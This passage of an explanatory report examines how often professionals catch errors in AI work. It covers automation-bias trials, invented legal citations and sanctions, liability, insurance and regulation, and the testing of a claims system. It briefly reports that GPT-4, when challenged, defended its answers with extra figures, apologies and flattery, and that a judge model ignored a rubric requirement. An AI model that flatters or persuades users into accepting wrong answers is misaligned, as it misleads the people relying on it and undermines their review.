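The shift is not universal. GPT-5.1 invented legal citations more often than an older model did, so a firm that stopped checking citations would be taking a risk. In NOHARM, omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in the weaker models than in the stronger ones.

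Discouraging a model from guessing could lead it to omit important points. Declining a question on a factual test leaves a visible blank, but in a report the model may leave out a point it is unsure about, and the reader can't tell whether it judged the point irrelevant. Asking the model to list unresolved questions could reveal some of these gaps, but not issues it never noticed.

### How wording affects readers' trust

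In experiments, people trust an answer more when it has features that are poor evidence of whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate.

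The researchers then reworded the explanations to sound less certain when the model had assigned a lower probability to its answer. People's estimates became more accurate, which suggests that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty that their ordinary prose doesn't convey.

The wording of a warning also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The participants in both experiments were not specialists judging work in their own field, and specialists may have other reasons to doubt an answer.

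Warnings help only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right, and a model adds a warning to 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. Answers with a warning are then right 35% of the time, compared with 94% for those without. If the model adds the same warning to all 100, they are right 80% of the time, and the warning doesn't help anyone choose which answers to send to a specialist.

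## Do professionals catch the errors when they review AI work?

In experiments, qualified people reviewing AI work have missed many of the errors and left out much of the AI's good advice. Yet organisations often answer worries about unreliable AI by saying that a qualified person will check its work. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that pharmaceutical executives told the researcher Steven Randazzo, "we have humans in the loop, so what's the big deal?" Lawyers likewise have a duty to check what they file in court, whichever tool drafted it.

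### Physicians who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026), a trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, tested for automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they have reason to doubt it. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional cases in 75 minutes. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o in addition to their usual resources.

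Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got the model's original recommendations. The other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians then graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
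| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who saw the wrong advice may have been closer to 40 points.

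Some of that loss may come from lacking correct advice rather than from being misled, because the comparison group had correct advice and nobody worked without AI. There was also no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but not enough. Other research suggests that wrong advice does cause harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below its baseline.

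### Consultants and a misleading spreadsheet

The 2023 experiment with management consultants did include people who worked without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 373 consultants at Boston Consulting Group a task designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but the right answer depended on details in interview notes.

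| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and a prompting guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The prompting guide seems to have made results worse, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. A second set of 385 consultants worked on tasks within GPT-4's range, such as inventing and marketing a new shoe. In this set, AI users completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated about a third higher.

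The coherence scores suggest that a manager would have had trouble spotting the wrong recommendations. The graders, who did not know the right answer, scored wrong recommendations written with AI at roughly 7 out of 10 and right ones written without it at about 6.

No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had shoe designers regrade the answers to the shoe tasks, which confirmed the benefit of AI there but did not retest the brand task. The evidence for the loss of accuracy therefore comes from one task, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 did badly on it. Current models might well solve it, so the experiment is now better evidence about people than about AI.

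Some consultants did question GPT-4's answers. Walsh describes an analysis of 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to check its advice on a similar task about clothing brands. When they challenged an answer, GPT-4 typically kept its conclusion and added more supporting figures, then apologies and flattery. The analysis does not show how many consultants changed their minds as a result, and newer models may respond differently. But a model's defence of its own answer is weak evidence that the answer is right, so it is safer to check the claim against a source outside the chat.

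### Physicians who left out good advice

Reviewers can also reject AI work that is correct. In NOHARM's randomised study, Wu and colleagues had each physician handle two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. AI help improved the physicians' plans, but the plans were still worse than those of leading models working alone.

The shortfall arose partly because the physicians made little use of the model. Some never consulted it, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physician left out of the plan.

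Wu and colleagues calculated how the physicians would have scored if they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own. The combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's alone, so each included useful recommendations that the other lacked. The scoring measures only medical benefit and harm, though, and a real clinic would also have to consider the cost of the extra tests.

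Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. One possible reason is that people, especially highly trained experts, often override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. A course that only teaches physicians to distrust AI could therefore lead them to reject more good advice as well as more bad.

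### Practised users and the failures they notice

Experience with AI might help people notice its errors. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined about 27,000 conversations between anonymous users and OpenAI models from May 2023 to July 2025. It compared the most and least skilled users after removing two large groups of unusual conversations. It counted a failure as "invisible" if nothing in the conversation showed that the user had noticed it.

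| | Most fluent users | Least fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64% | 24% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 22.1% | 85.6% |
| Invisible failures per 100 conversations | 14 | 21 |

Fluent users had more failures, partly because they attempted harder tasks. Their failures were far more likely to be visible, but because they had more of them, they still had about two-thirds as many invisible failures per conversation as the least fluent users (last row, which follows from the other two).

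Language models did all the labelling, using only the transcripts. Three models looked for signs of trouble, such as a user's correction or an answer to the wrong question, and one of them then decided whether the conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible. This method can overcount or undercount invisible failures. If a lawyer noticed an invented case, closed the chat and found a real one elsewhere, the failure would count as invisible. If neither the user nor the labelling models recognised an outdated tax rule, the conversation would count as a success.

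The link between fluency and visible failures also partly follows from how the terms were defined. A separate model rated users as fluent if they did things like questioning and refining answers, and those actions also make failures visible. Potts and Sudhof did not measure users' expertise in the subject of the conversation, so their results don't show whether an experienced accountant would catch more accounting errors. But they found that, other things being equal, failures on more complex tasks were less visible, which is a bad sign for expert work.

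### When the reviewer and the model make the same mistakes

A reviewer can correct only the errors they would not have made themselves. Suppose a model and a reviewer, working separately, each get 10% of cases wrong. Both will be wrong on 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1) if their errors are independent, but might be wrong on 6% if the model and reviewer tend to struggle with the same cases.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
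|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Only the model wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Share of the model's errors that the reviewer could catch | 90% | 40% |

If the members of each pair give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, the pair with overlapping errors agrees on 92% of cases and the independent pair on 82%. A firm that treated agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the pair with overlapping errors, even though 6.5% of its agreed answers are wrong, compared with 1.2% for the independent pair.

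Independent errors are not enough, because someone still has to settle the disagreements. If the reviewer's first view always prevails, 10% of the final answers will be wrong, the same as if the reviewer had worked alone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recommends sending disagreements to an independent second clinician. This would add 180 reviews for the independent pair in the table.

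There are good reasons to expect some overlap between the errors AI makes and the ones reviewers miss. Amoei and colleagues point out that a model trained on medical text may learn the same mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians, and that some cases are hard for everyone. In mammography, for example, AI has trouble with many of the lesions that radiologists find difficult. Private rules can cause overlap too. A new underwriter who has never heard of an unwritten exception can't catch a model's failure to apply it.

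People still seem to differ from models more than models differ from each other. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 cases in which the errors of physicians and models were more diverse than those of different models. A second model can also help with review, preferably one from another developer. In NOHARM, answers scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when a model reviewed other models' work than when it reviewed its own.

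An organisation can measure the overlap by having its staff and the model answer the same cases separately, but a reliable measurement takes many cases. For error rates slightly below those in the table, Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair with truly independent errors would pass their test of independence in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, but in 60% of audits with 20,000.

### Time, seniority and loss of practice

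Careful review uses up some of the time that AI is meant to save. The consultants who used GPT-4 spent 18% to 30% less time on the brand task than those without it, and were wrong more often. Working faster may not have caused the errors, but the consultants could have spent the saved time reading the interview notes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A hurried reviewer is therefore likely to miss an omission in a long file.

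Senior reviewers do better but are still vulnerable. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
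|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases might conclude that its junior staff could check the AI's work. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got over half of those mammograms wrong.

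Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study in which wrong AI answers with fluent explanations lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. This result conflicts with the trial in Pakistan. Differences in the cases, the physicians' experience and the plausibility of the errors could all have contributed.

Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Medical Economics cites evidence that endoscopists became less proficient after using AI in colonoscopies. That AI analyses images, and there is little direct evidence about people who review written work. But if senior staff catch more errors because they spent years doing the work themselves, an organisation whose juniors only check AI drafts may eventually run short of good reviewers.

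### Review designs that have helped

Giving physicians access to a chatbot did little to improve their diagnostic scores in an early trial. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in 2024, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

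In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a more structured method with 70 US clinicians, using the same cases. The clinician and a customised version of GPT-4 each assessed the case. The system then listed where they agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's assessment first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone.

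The clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's assessment scored 75%. They improved to 82% after seeing it, but some of that gain could have come from taking a second look at the case. After consulting the AI, they improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not reliably different from either group's score.

Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's, so that a wrong suggestion can't influence it. In the trial, the overall difference between the two orders could have been due to chance, but clinicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers did not plant errors, so these averages don't show which order is better when the model is wrong.

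The clinician's answer can also influence the model's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's assessment contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician answered first, and 3% when the AI answered first. An organisation that wants an independent second opinion should therefore keep the reviewer's answer out of the prompt until the model has given its own.

Showing reviewers a model's explanations is a less reliable safeguard. In an experiment covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians were 61.7% accurate with predictions from a systematically biased model and 63.9% accurate when the same predictions came with explanations. That difference could have been due to chance.

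## What has happened when unchecked errors reached courts and customers?

Errors that reviewers miss are easiest to trace in court, where an opponent has a reason to check every citation and the judge often writes down what went wrong. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

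### Are invented citations becoming rarer?

*Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) notes that the database had about 90 entries in the spring of 2025 and 1,333 a year later. But the number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with only 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

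Some of the decline may come from cases nobody has found yet. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of only 712 at the end of December 2025. Over 200 older cases seem to have been found since then, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too. At its current pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases, and late discoveries would have to nearly double that number to match the third. The decline is probably real but smaller than it looks.

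The errors are also changing. In February, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed that they are now often false quotations or false statements of law, according to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026). These are harder to find than a case that does not exist.

### What the count leaves out

A count of failures doesn't measure how often AI-assisted filings are sound. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares an earlier total of 955 US cases with the roughly 40 million court cases filed in the country since January 2023, and gives a rate of about one in 41,000. But the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI. If AI helped with filings in 5% of them, the rate would be about one in 2,100, and if it helped in half, about one in 21,000.

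The count also excludes errors that nobody caught. In a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the judge found eight citations that misstated the law, came from the wrong jurisdiction or contained inaccurate quotations. The judge then waited to see how the other side would respond, and its lawyers flagged one false quotation. A busier judge might have relied on those lawyers and never learned of the other errors.

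Trackers can also overcount AI errors. Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. One entry concerns a filing for the insurer Liberty Mutual, although the court later accepted a technical audit that pointed to a human source for the errors. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), another tracker listed a Nebraska case as an AI incident in December 2026, even though the lawyer denied using AI and the court did not decide where two fictitious citations came from.

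Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. In 2025, Stanford CIS examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that most came from solo practitioners or small firms. Large firms have more people to check their work, but they have had failures too.

### A Delaware brief from prompt to sanction

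The partner who signed the brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees, chaired the AI subcommittee at the Wilmington law firm Richards, Layton & Finger. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that he was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, and used it to help draft and condense arguments. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy and completeness. The partner left the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, then filed the brief on 22 January 2026 without verifying the authorities himself.

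Five days later, the opposing lawyers told the court that the brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The partner admitted the next day that he had used AI, blamed an oversight in the paralegal's review and filed a corrected version. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the judge found that the correction had removed quotation marks but kept inaccurate descriptions of the cases (Will, 2026).

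One of those descriptions concerned *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, which the corrected brief cited for the idea that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have a personal financial stake in its success. The case is real, but it is about using company money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea. Software that only confirms whether a case exists would have accepted the citation. A search for false quotations would also have missed the error because the quotation marks were gone, so someone had to read the decision to find it.

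The partner then complained that his opponents should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will replied that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations. The partner's clients still won the fee dispute in February, but Will kept the question of sanctions open and in July ordered the partner and the firm to explain what had happened.

On 13 November, the court ordered the partner to pay $2,500 himself. Under the court's Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry, and Will held that the lawyer cannot delegate this duty to a paralegal or a program. The rule normally makes the firm jointly responsible, but Will spared the firm because the policy and the firm's AI ethics training, which over 200 employees had completed, counted as exceptional circumstances.

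That gives other firms a good reason to adopt similar safeguards, but less reason to check whether their lawyers follow them, which is where this firm's safeguards failed.

### Other failures of review

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, had a similar failure that spring. On 9 April it filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case that contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out the errors, and a Sullivan & Cromwell partner apologised to the judge on 18 April. Mukunda reports that lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policies and that a second review had also missed the errors. The firm then rechecked every filing in the matter and found no other errors that it believed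 came from AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

An invented case can reach a court even when nobody sets out to use a chatbot. In a case before the High Court in London, a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service cited a precedent that did not exist. The *Guardian* understood that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to a report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). A firm that restricts only dedicated AI tools would not prevent this. By late October, the barrister Matthew Lee had recorded 100 suspected or confirmed cases in the UK, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

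### Who pays for an error in court

US courts usually look first at who signed the filing. In February 2026, the US District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five attorneys who had signed filings with invented or misrepresented authorities had broken the rule governing signed filings. It imposed no further sanctions on one and punished the others according to their roles.

A federal magistrate judge in Delaware made a similar distinction in November. Three attorneys had breached professional rules with a brief that contained AI-generated authorities, but the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third was local counsel, a lawyer who helps out-of-state colleagues appear in a court. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.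 The lack of time did not excuse his breach, though it seems to have counted in his favour when the judge set the penalty.

In an insurance case, a court-appointed special master sanctioned the law firms K&L Gates and Ellis George but none of the individual attorneys, calling the episode a "collective debacle", the ABA Journal reports. The result in *Leiske* was the reverse, so neither a firm nor its lawyers can be sure in advance who will pay.

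Clients can suffer too. In the Massachusetts insurance coverage dispute, a federal judge found inaccurate and fictitious citations and holdings in three of the policyholders' filings. The judge barred their California attorney from the case partway through and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In another case, a court ordered both the defendants and their counsel to compensate the plaintiff for the delay, according to the American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

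Court fines for unchecked AI errors are often small. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* reports that a Los Angeles judge fined an attorney for State Farm $999.99 for invented cases and quotations, one cent less than the amount that would have required notice to the state bar. But Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a judge imposed sanctions on a New York attorney that ended the case, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

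A lawyer's response to the discovery of an error can matter as much as the error itself. In August, the US District Court for the District of Delaware declined to sanction an attorney who had disclosed his errors quickly and taken full responsibility. By contrast, a federal government lawyer told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake and did not mention AI. Brinsa reports that the Justice Department's misconduct office concluded the lawyer had intentionally breached his duty of candour.

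None of these decisions penalised the company that made the AI tool. Court rules on filings apply to attorneys, law firms and the parties, so a firm that wanted its vendor to share the cost would have to bring a separate claim, probably under their contract.

### Consultants, airlines and health insurers

When an error reaches a customer rather than a court, responsibility depends more on what the company promised. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian small-claims tribunal decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel.

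Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The conversation took place in November 2022, so the case is weak evidence of how accurate current models are. The tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to a more capable chatbot, although the decision does not bind other courts.

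In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report worth about A$440,000 to Australia's employment department on the computer system behind automatic penalties for welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. They may well have been sound, but readers could no longer rely on the references to check them.

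Both errors came to light because an outsider could compare the text with a public source. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for care often can't see how the insurer decided. In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, families allege that the insurer used a prediction program called nH Predict to cut off care for elderly patients. In February 2025, a federal judge allowed their breach-of-contract claims to proceed. The families rely partly on policy documents that said doctors would make such decisions. nH Predict is not a language model, but an insurer that replaced a promised medical review with a chatbot could face the same argument.

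### Rules that require testing or human review

Most of the relevant rules are older professional duties that also apply to AI. They usually make someone responsible for the result without specifying how much testing or checking is enough.

| Field | Rule or guidance | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | American Bar Association, Formal Opinion 512 | Checking of AI output to a degree that suits the tool and the task | Issued July 2024, advisory |
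| Insurance | Model bulletin of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) | A written AI programme, testing for errors and bias, and checks on vendors | Issued December 2023, applies only in states that adopt it |
| Health insurance | California's SB 1120 | A doctor or other qualified clinician must decide whether to refuse care on medical grounds | Took effect January 2025 |
| Medicine | California's AB 3030 | A disclaimer on AI-written messages about a patient's health, unless a licensed clinician reviews them | Took effect January 2025 |
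| Securities | Regulatory Notice 24-09 from FINRA, which oversees US brokers | Supervision of AI under existing rules | Issued June 2024, creates no new duties |
| Tax | US Treasury Circular 230 | Due diligence when preparing returns and advising clients | Binding, older than generative AI |

About half of US states had adopted the NAIC bulletin by 2025. It calls for stronger controls where an error could do more harm to consumers, but does not require a person to review every decision. An insurer therefore has to be able to justify its choice of controls.

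Courts are starting to impose more specific duties on filers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one US state changed its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that UK safeguards on the use of AI in court documents were still proposals in November, and that lawyers were unsure what would count as AI influencing a witness's evidence.

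The European Union's AI Act goes further for uses it classes as high-risk. Developers must test systems for these uses and design them so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use the systems must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act lists automation bias among the things overseers should be aware of.

But the high-risk list covers only a small part of the work in these four fields. It includes credit scoring, pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, emergency patient triage, and tools that help judges interpret the law. It leaves out law firms' deal reports, banks' valuation spreadsheets and decisions on motor claims. The original text applied the duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as many medical devices a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission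 proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

### Will insurance pay?

Professional liability insurance normally covers a law or accountancy firm for losses that its negligent work causes a client. If the policy does not mention AI, the firm can argue that a bad memo is covered whether a person or a model drafted it. But such policies often exclude fines and court sanctions, so a lawyer may still have to pay those personally.

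Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so the exclusions matter more to a company whose chatbot defames someone than to a bank with a faulty valuation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability, covering claims that arise from any actual or alleged use of AI. An insurer could try to use that wording to reject a claim over a missed contract clause just because a model wrote the first draft, even if a lawyer had reviewed it.

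Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025, the start-up Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when a system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

This kind of insurance is poorly suited to capability cliffs. Suppose a firm's model answers 95% of all questions correctly but only 60% of those on local insolvency law, and both figures stay the same for a year. If a client loses money on the model's insolvency advice, the policy might not pay, because the weakness was there from the start and the model has not deteriorated.

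## How should an organisation test a system before relying on it?

An insurer might want a language model to help with commercial claims, which businesses make for fires, crashed vans or injured customers. It can use published scores to choose which models to try, but not to predict how often a system will be wrong on the insurer's own claims, because no public test contains the company's policy wordings, private rules and mix of customers.

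The insurer first has to decide what it is testing. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, argue that a firm should test the whole deployed system, including the model version, its tools, its access rights and the software around it. They ask firms to state what the system may do, in what setting, how independently and under what controls, specifically enough that a test could prove the statement false. The insurer might write that the system recommends a decision and a payment on claims of up to $250,000, and that an adjuster approves every payment. If the insurer later wants the system to pay claims by itself, it needs new tests, even if the model stays the same.

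### Choosing the claims

The obvious approach is to pick recent claims at random, but a random sample contains very few of the rare kinds. In this invented example, the system is right 95% of the time overall:

| Type of claim | Share of all claims | Right | Errors per 1,000 claims of all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 55% | 98% | 11 |
| Vehicle fleets | 25% | 96% | 10 |
| Liability | 15% | 94% | 9 |
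| Pollution | 5% | 60% | 20 |
| All | 100% | 95% | 50 |

Pollution claims make up 5% of the work and 40% of the errors. A random sample of 200 claims would include only about ten of them, and a system that gets 60% of pollution claims right has a one in six chance of getting at least eight of those ten right. If the test included 100 pollution claims, the same system's measured accuracy would usually fall between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to act on.

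The insurer should therefore draw a fixed number of claims of each type, say 100, and add extra claims that are unusually large or difficult. The plain average of such a sample would understate the system's accuracy on the real mix of work. With 100 claims of each type, the system in the table would score 87%, so the insurer has to weight each type's result by its share of the real work to get the overall figure of 95%.

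Adjusters should rate the difficulty of each claim before anyone runs the model, so that its results can't influence their ratings. They should also remove anything written after the original decision, such as the settlement letter, which would give away the answer.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Experts can improve a test by reviewing the whole set-up as well as individual tasks. For UNDERWRITE, the underwriting test described earlier, Dsouza and colleagues asked professional underwriters to rate the realism of the tasks and the fictional applicants. The underwriters pointed out that some tasks made sense for one applicant but not for another. They accepted 55% of the tasks in the first round and 88% after revisions.

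The underwriters also reviewed the guidelines, data and full set of tasks in two sessions totalling 45 minutes. Dsouza and colleagues say this spared them further rounds of checking individual tasks. They had no comparison to prove it, but 45 minutes is little time to spend. The insurer's adjusters could use a similar session to point out that real claim files contain superseded policy wordings and unanswered emails, which a tidy test folder would lack.

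Practitioners should also write the criteria for grading. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had language models choose the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs. Each model judged without a rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with one written by people. The table shows how often three of the models chose the answer that people preferred; guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
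|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

One question asked for the savings on "120000 for 30 year" but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked for the rate. A claims system could make the same mistake by assuming a standard excess (the part of a loss that the customer pays) when the file doesn't state one.

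Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs in which the worse answer was often longer, better formatted or more confident, so human rubrics would probably help less on ordinary answers. The subjects were also general, such as coding and chat. But *RubricRAG* (2026) also found that criteria people had written for each medical question helped judges more than broader criteria did.

The adjusters then mark which failures are critical. For a claim about a leaking fuel tank, their list might include the following:

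| Criterion | If the system gets it wrong |
|---|---|
| The policy covers sudden leaks but not gradual ones | Critical, because it could reverse the decision |
| A separate limit applies to clean-up costs | Critical, because the insurer could overpay |
| The insurer must notify its reinsurer within 30 days | Critical, because the insurer could lose its own cover |
| The summary gives the policy number | Minor |

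A recommendation with any critical failure should fail, however well it does on everything else. Hsu and colleagues call pass-or-fail conditions like this "floors". The insurer should apply this rule with ordinary software instead of leaving it to the judge. In *RubricBench*, one judge noted that an answer lacked something the rubric required, but chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

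### Running each claim more than once

A system that gets a claim right once may get it wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published on 24 November 2026, measures this on questions that most people can answer. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with four versions of a task. In one prompt, the system has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

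The top five models averaged 85.8% for getting every version right every time, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so they usually had the necessary ability but did not use it consistently.

These tasks are elementary by design, so results on them are weak evidence of how consistent a model would be on a pollution claim. Models also fail them more often than they fail simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it. Still, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so an insurer whose files contain photographs of damage and scanned invoices should test those separately.

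Consistency can be much worse on specialist work. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on planning and scheduling problems of the kind operations researchers solve. The model passed 39.6% of the easy tasks on average and 21.9% in all three runs. On the hard tasks, it passed 13.7% on average and 2.9%, or one task out of 34, in all three runs.

A system's total score can also stay the same while its results on individual tasks change. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of 555 tasks in each of two successive rounds, but 15 tasks went from pass to fail and another 15 from fail to pass. Over three rounds, it passed an average of 85.5% of tasks per round, but only 78.2% in all three.

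More runs reveal more of these unstable cases. If the system gets a certain claim wrong one time in five, three runs have a 49% chance of showing at least one error, and five runs have a 67% chance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also recommend changing details that should not matter, such as the wording of a request, the format of dates or the order of fields in a database. The insurer could change the order of each claim's documents between runs. In the paper's tests of 15 models released over 24 months, reliability improved much less than accuracy.

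### How many clean cases are enough?

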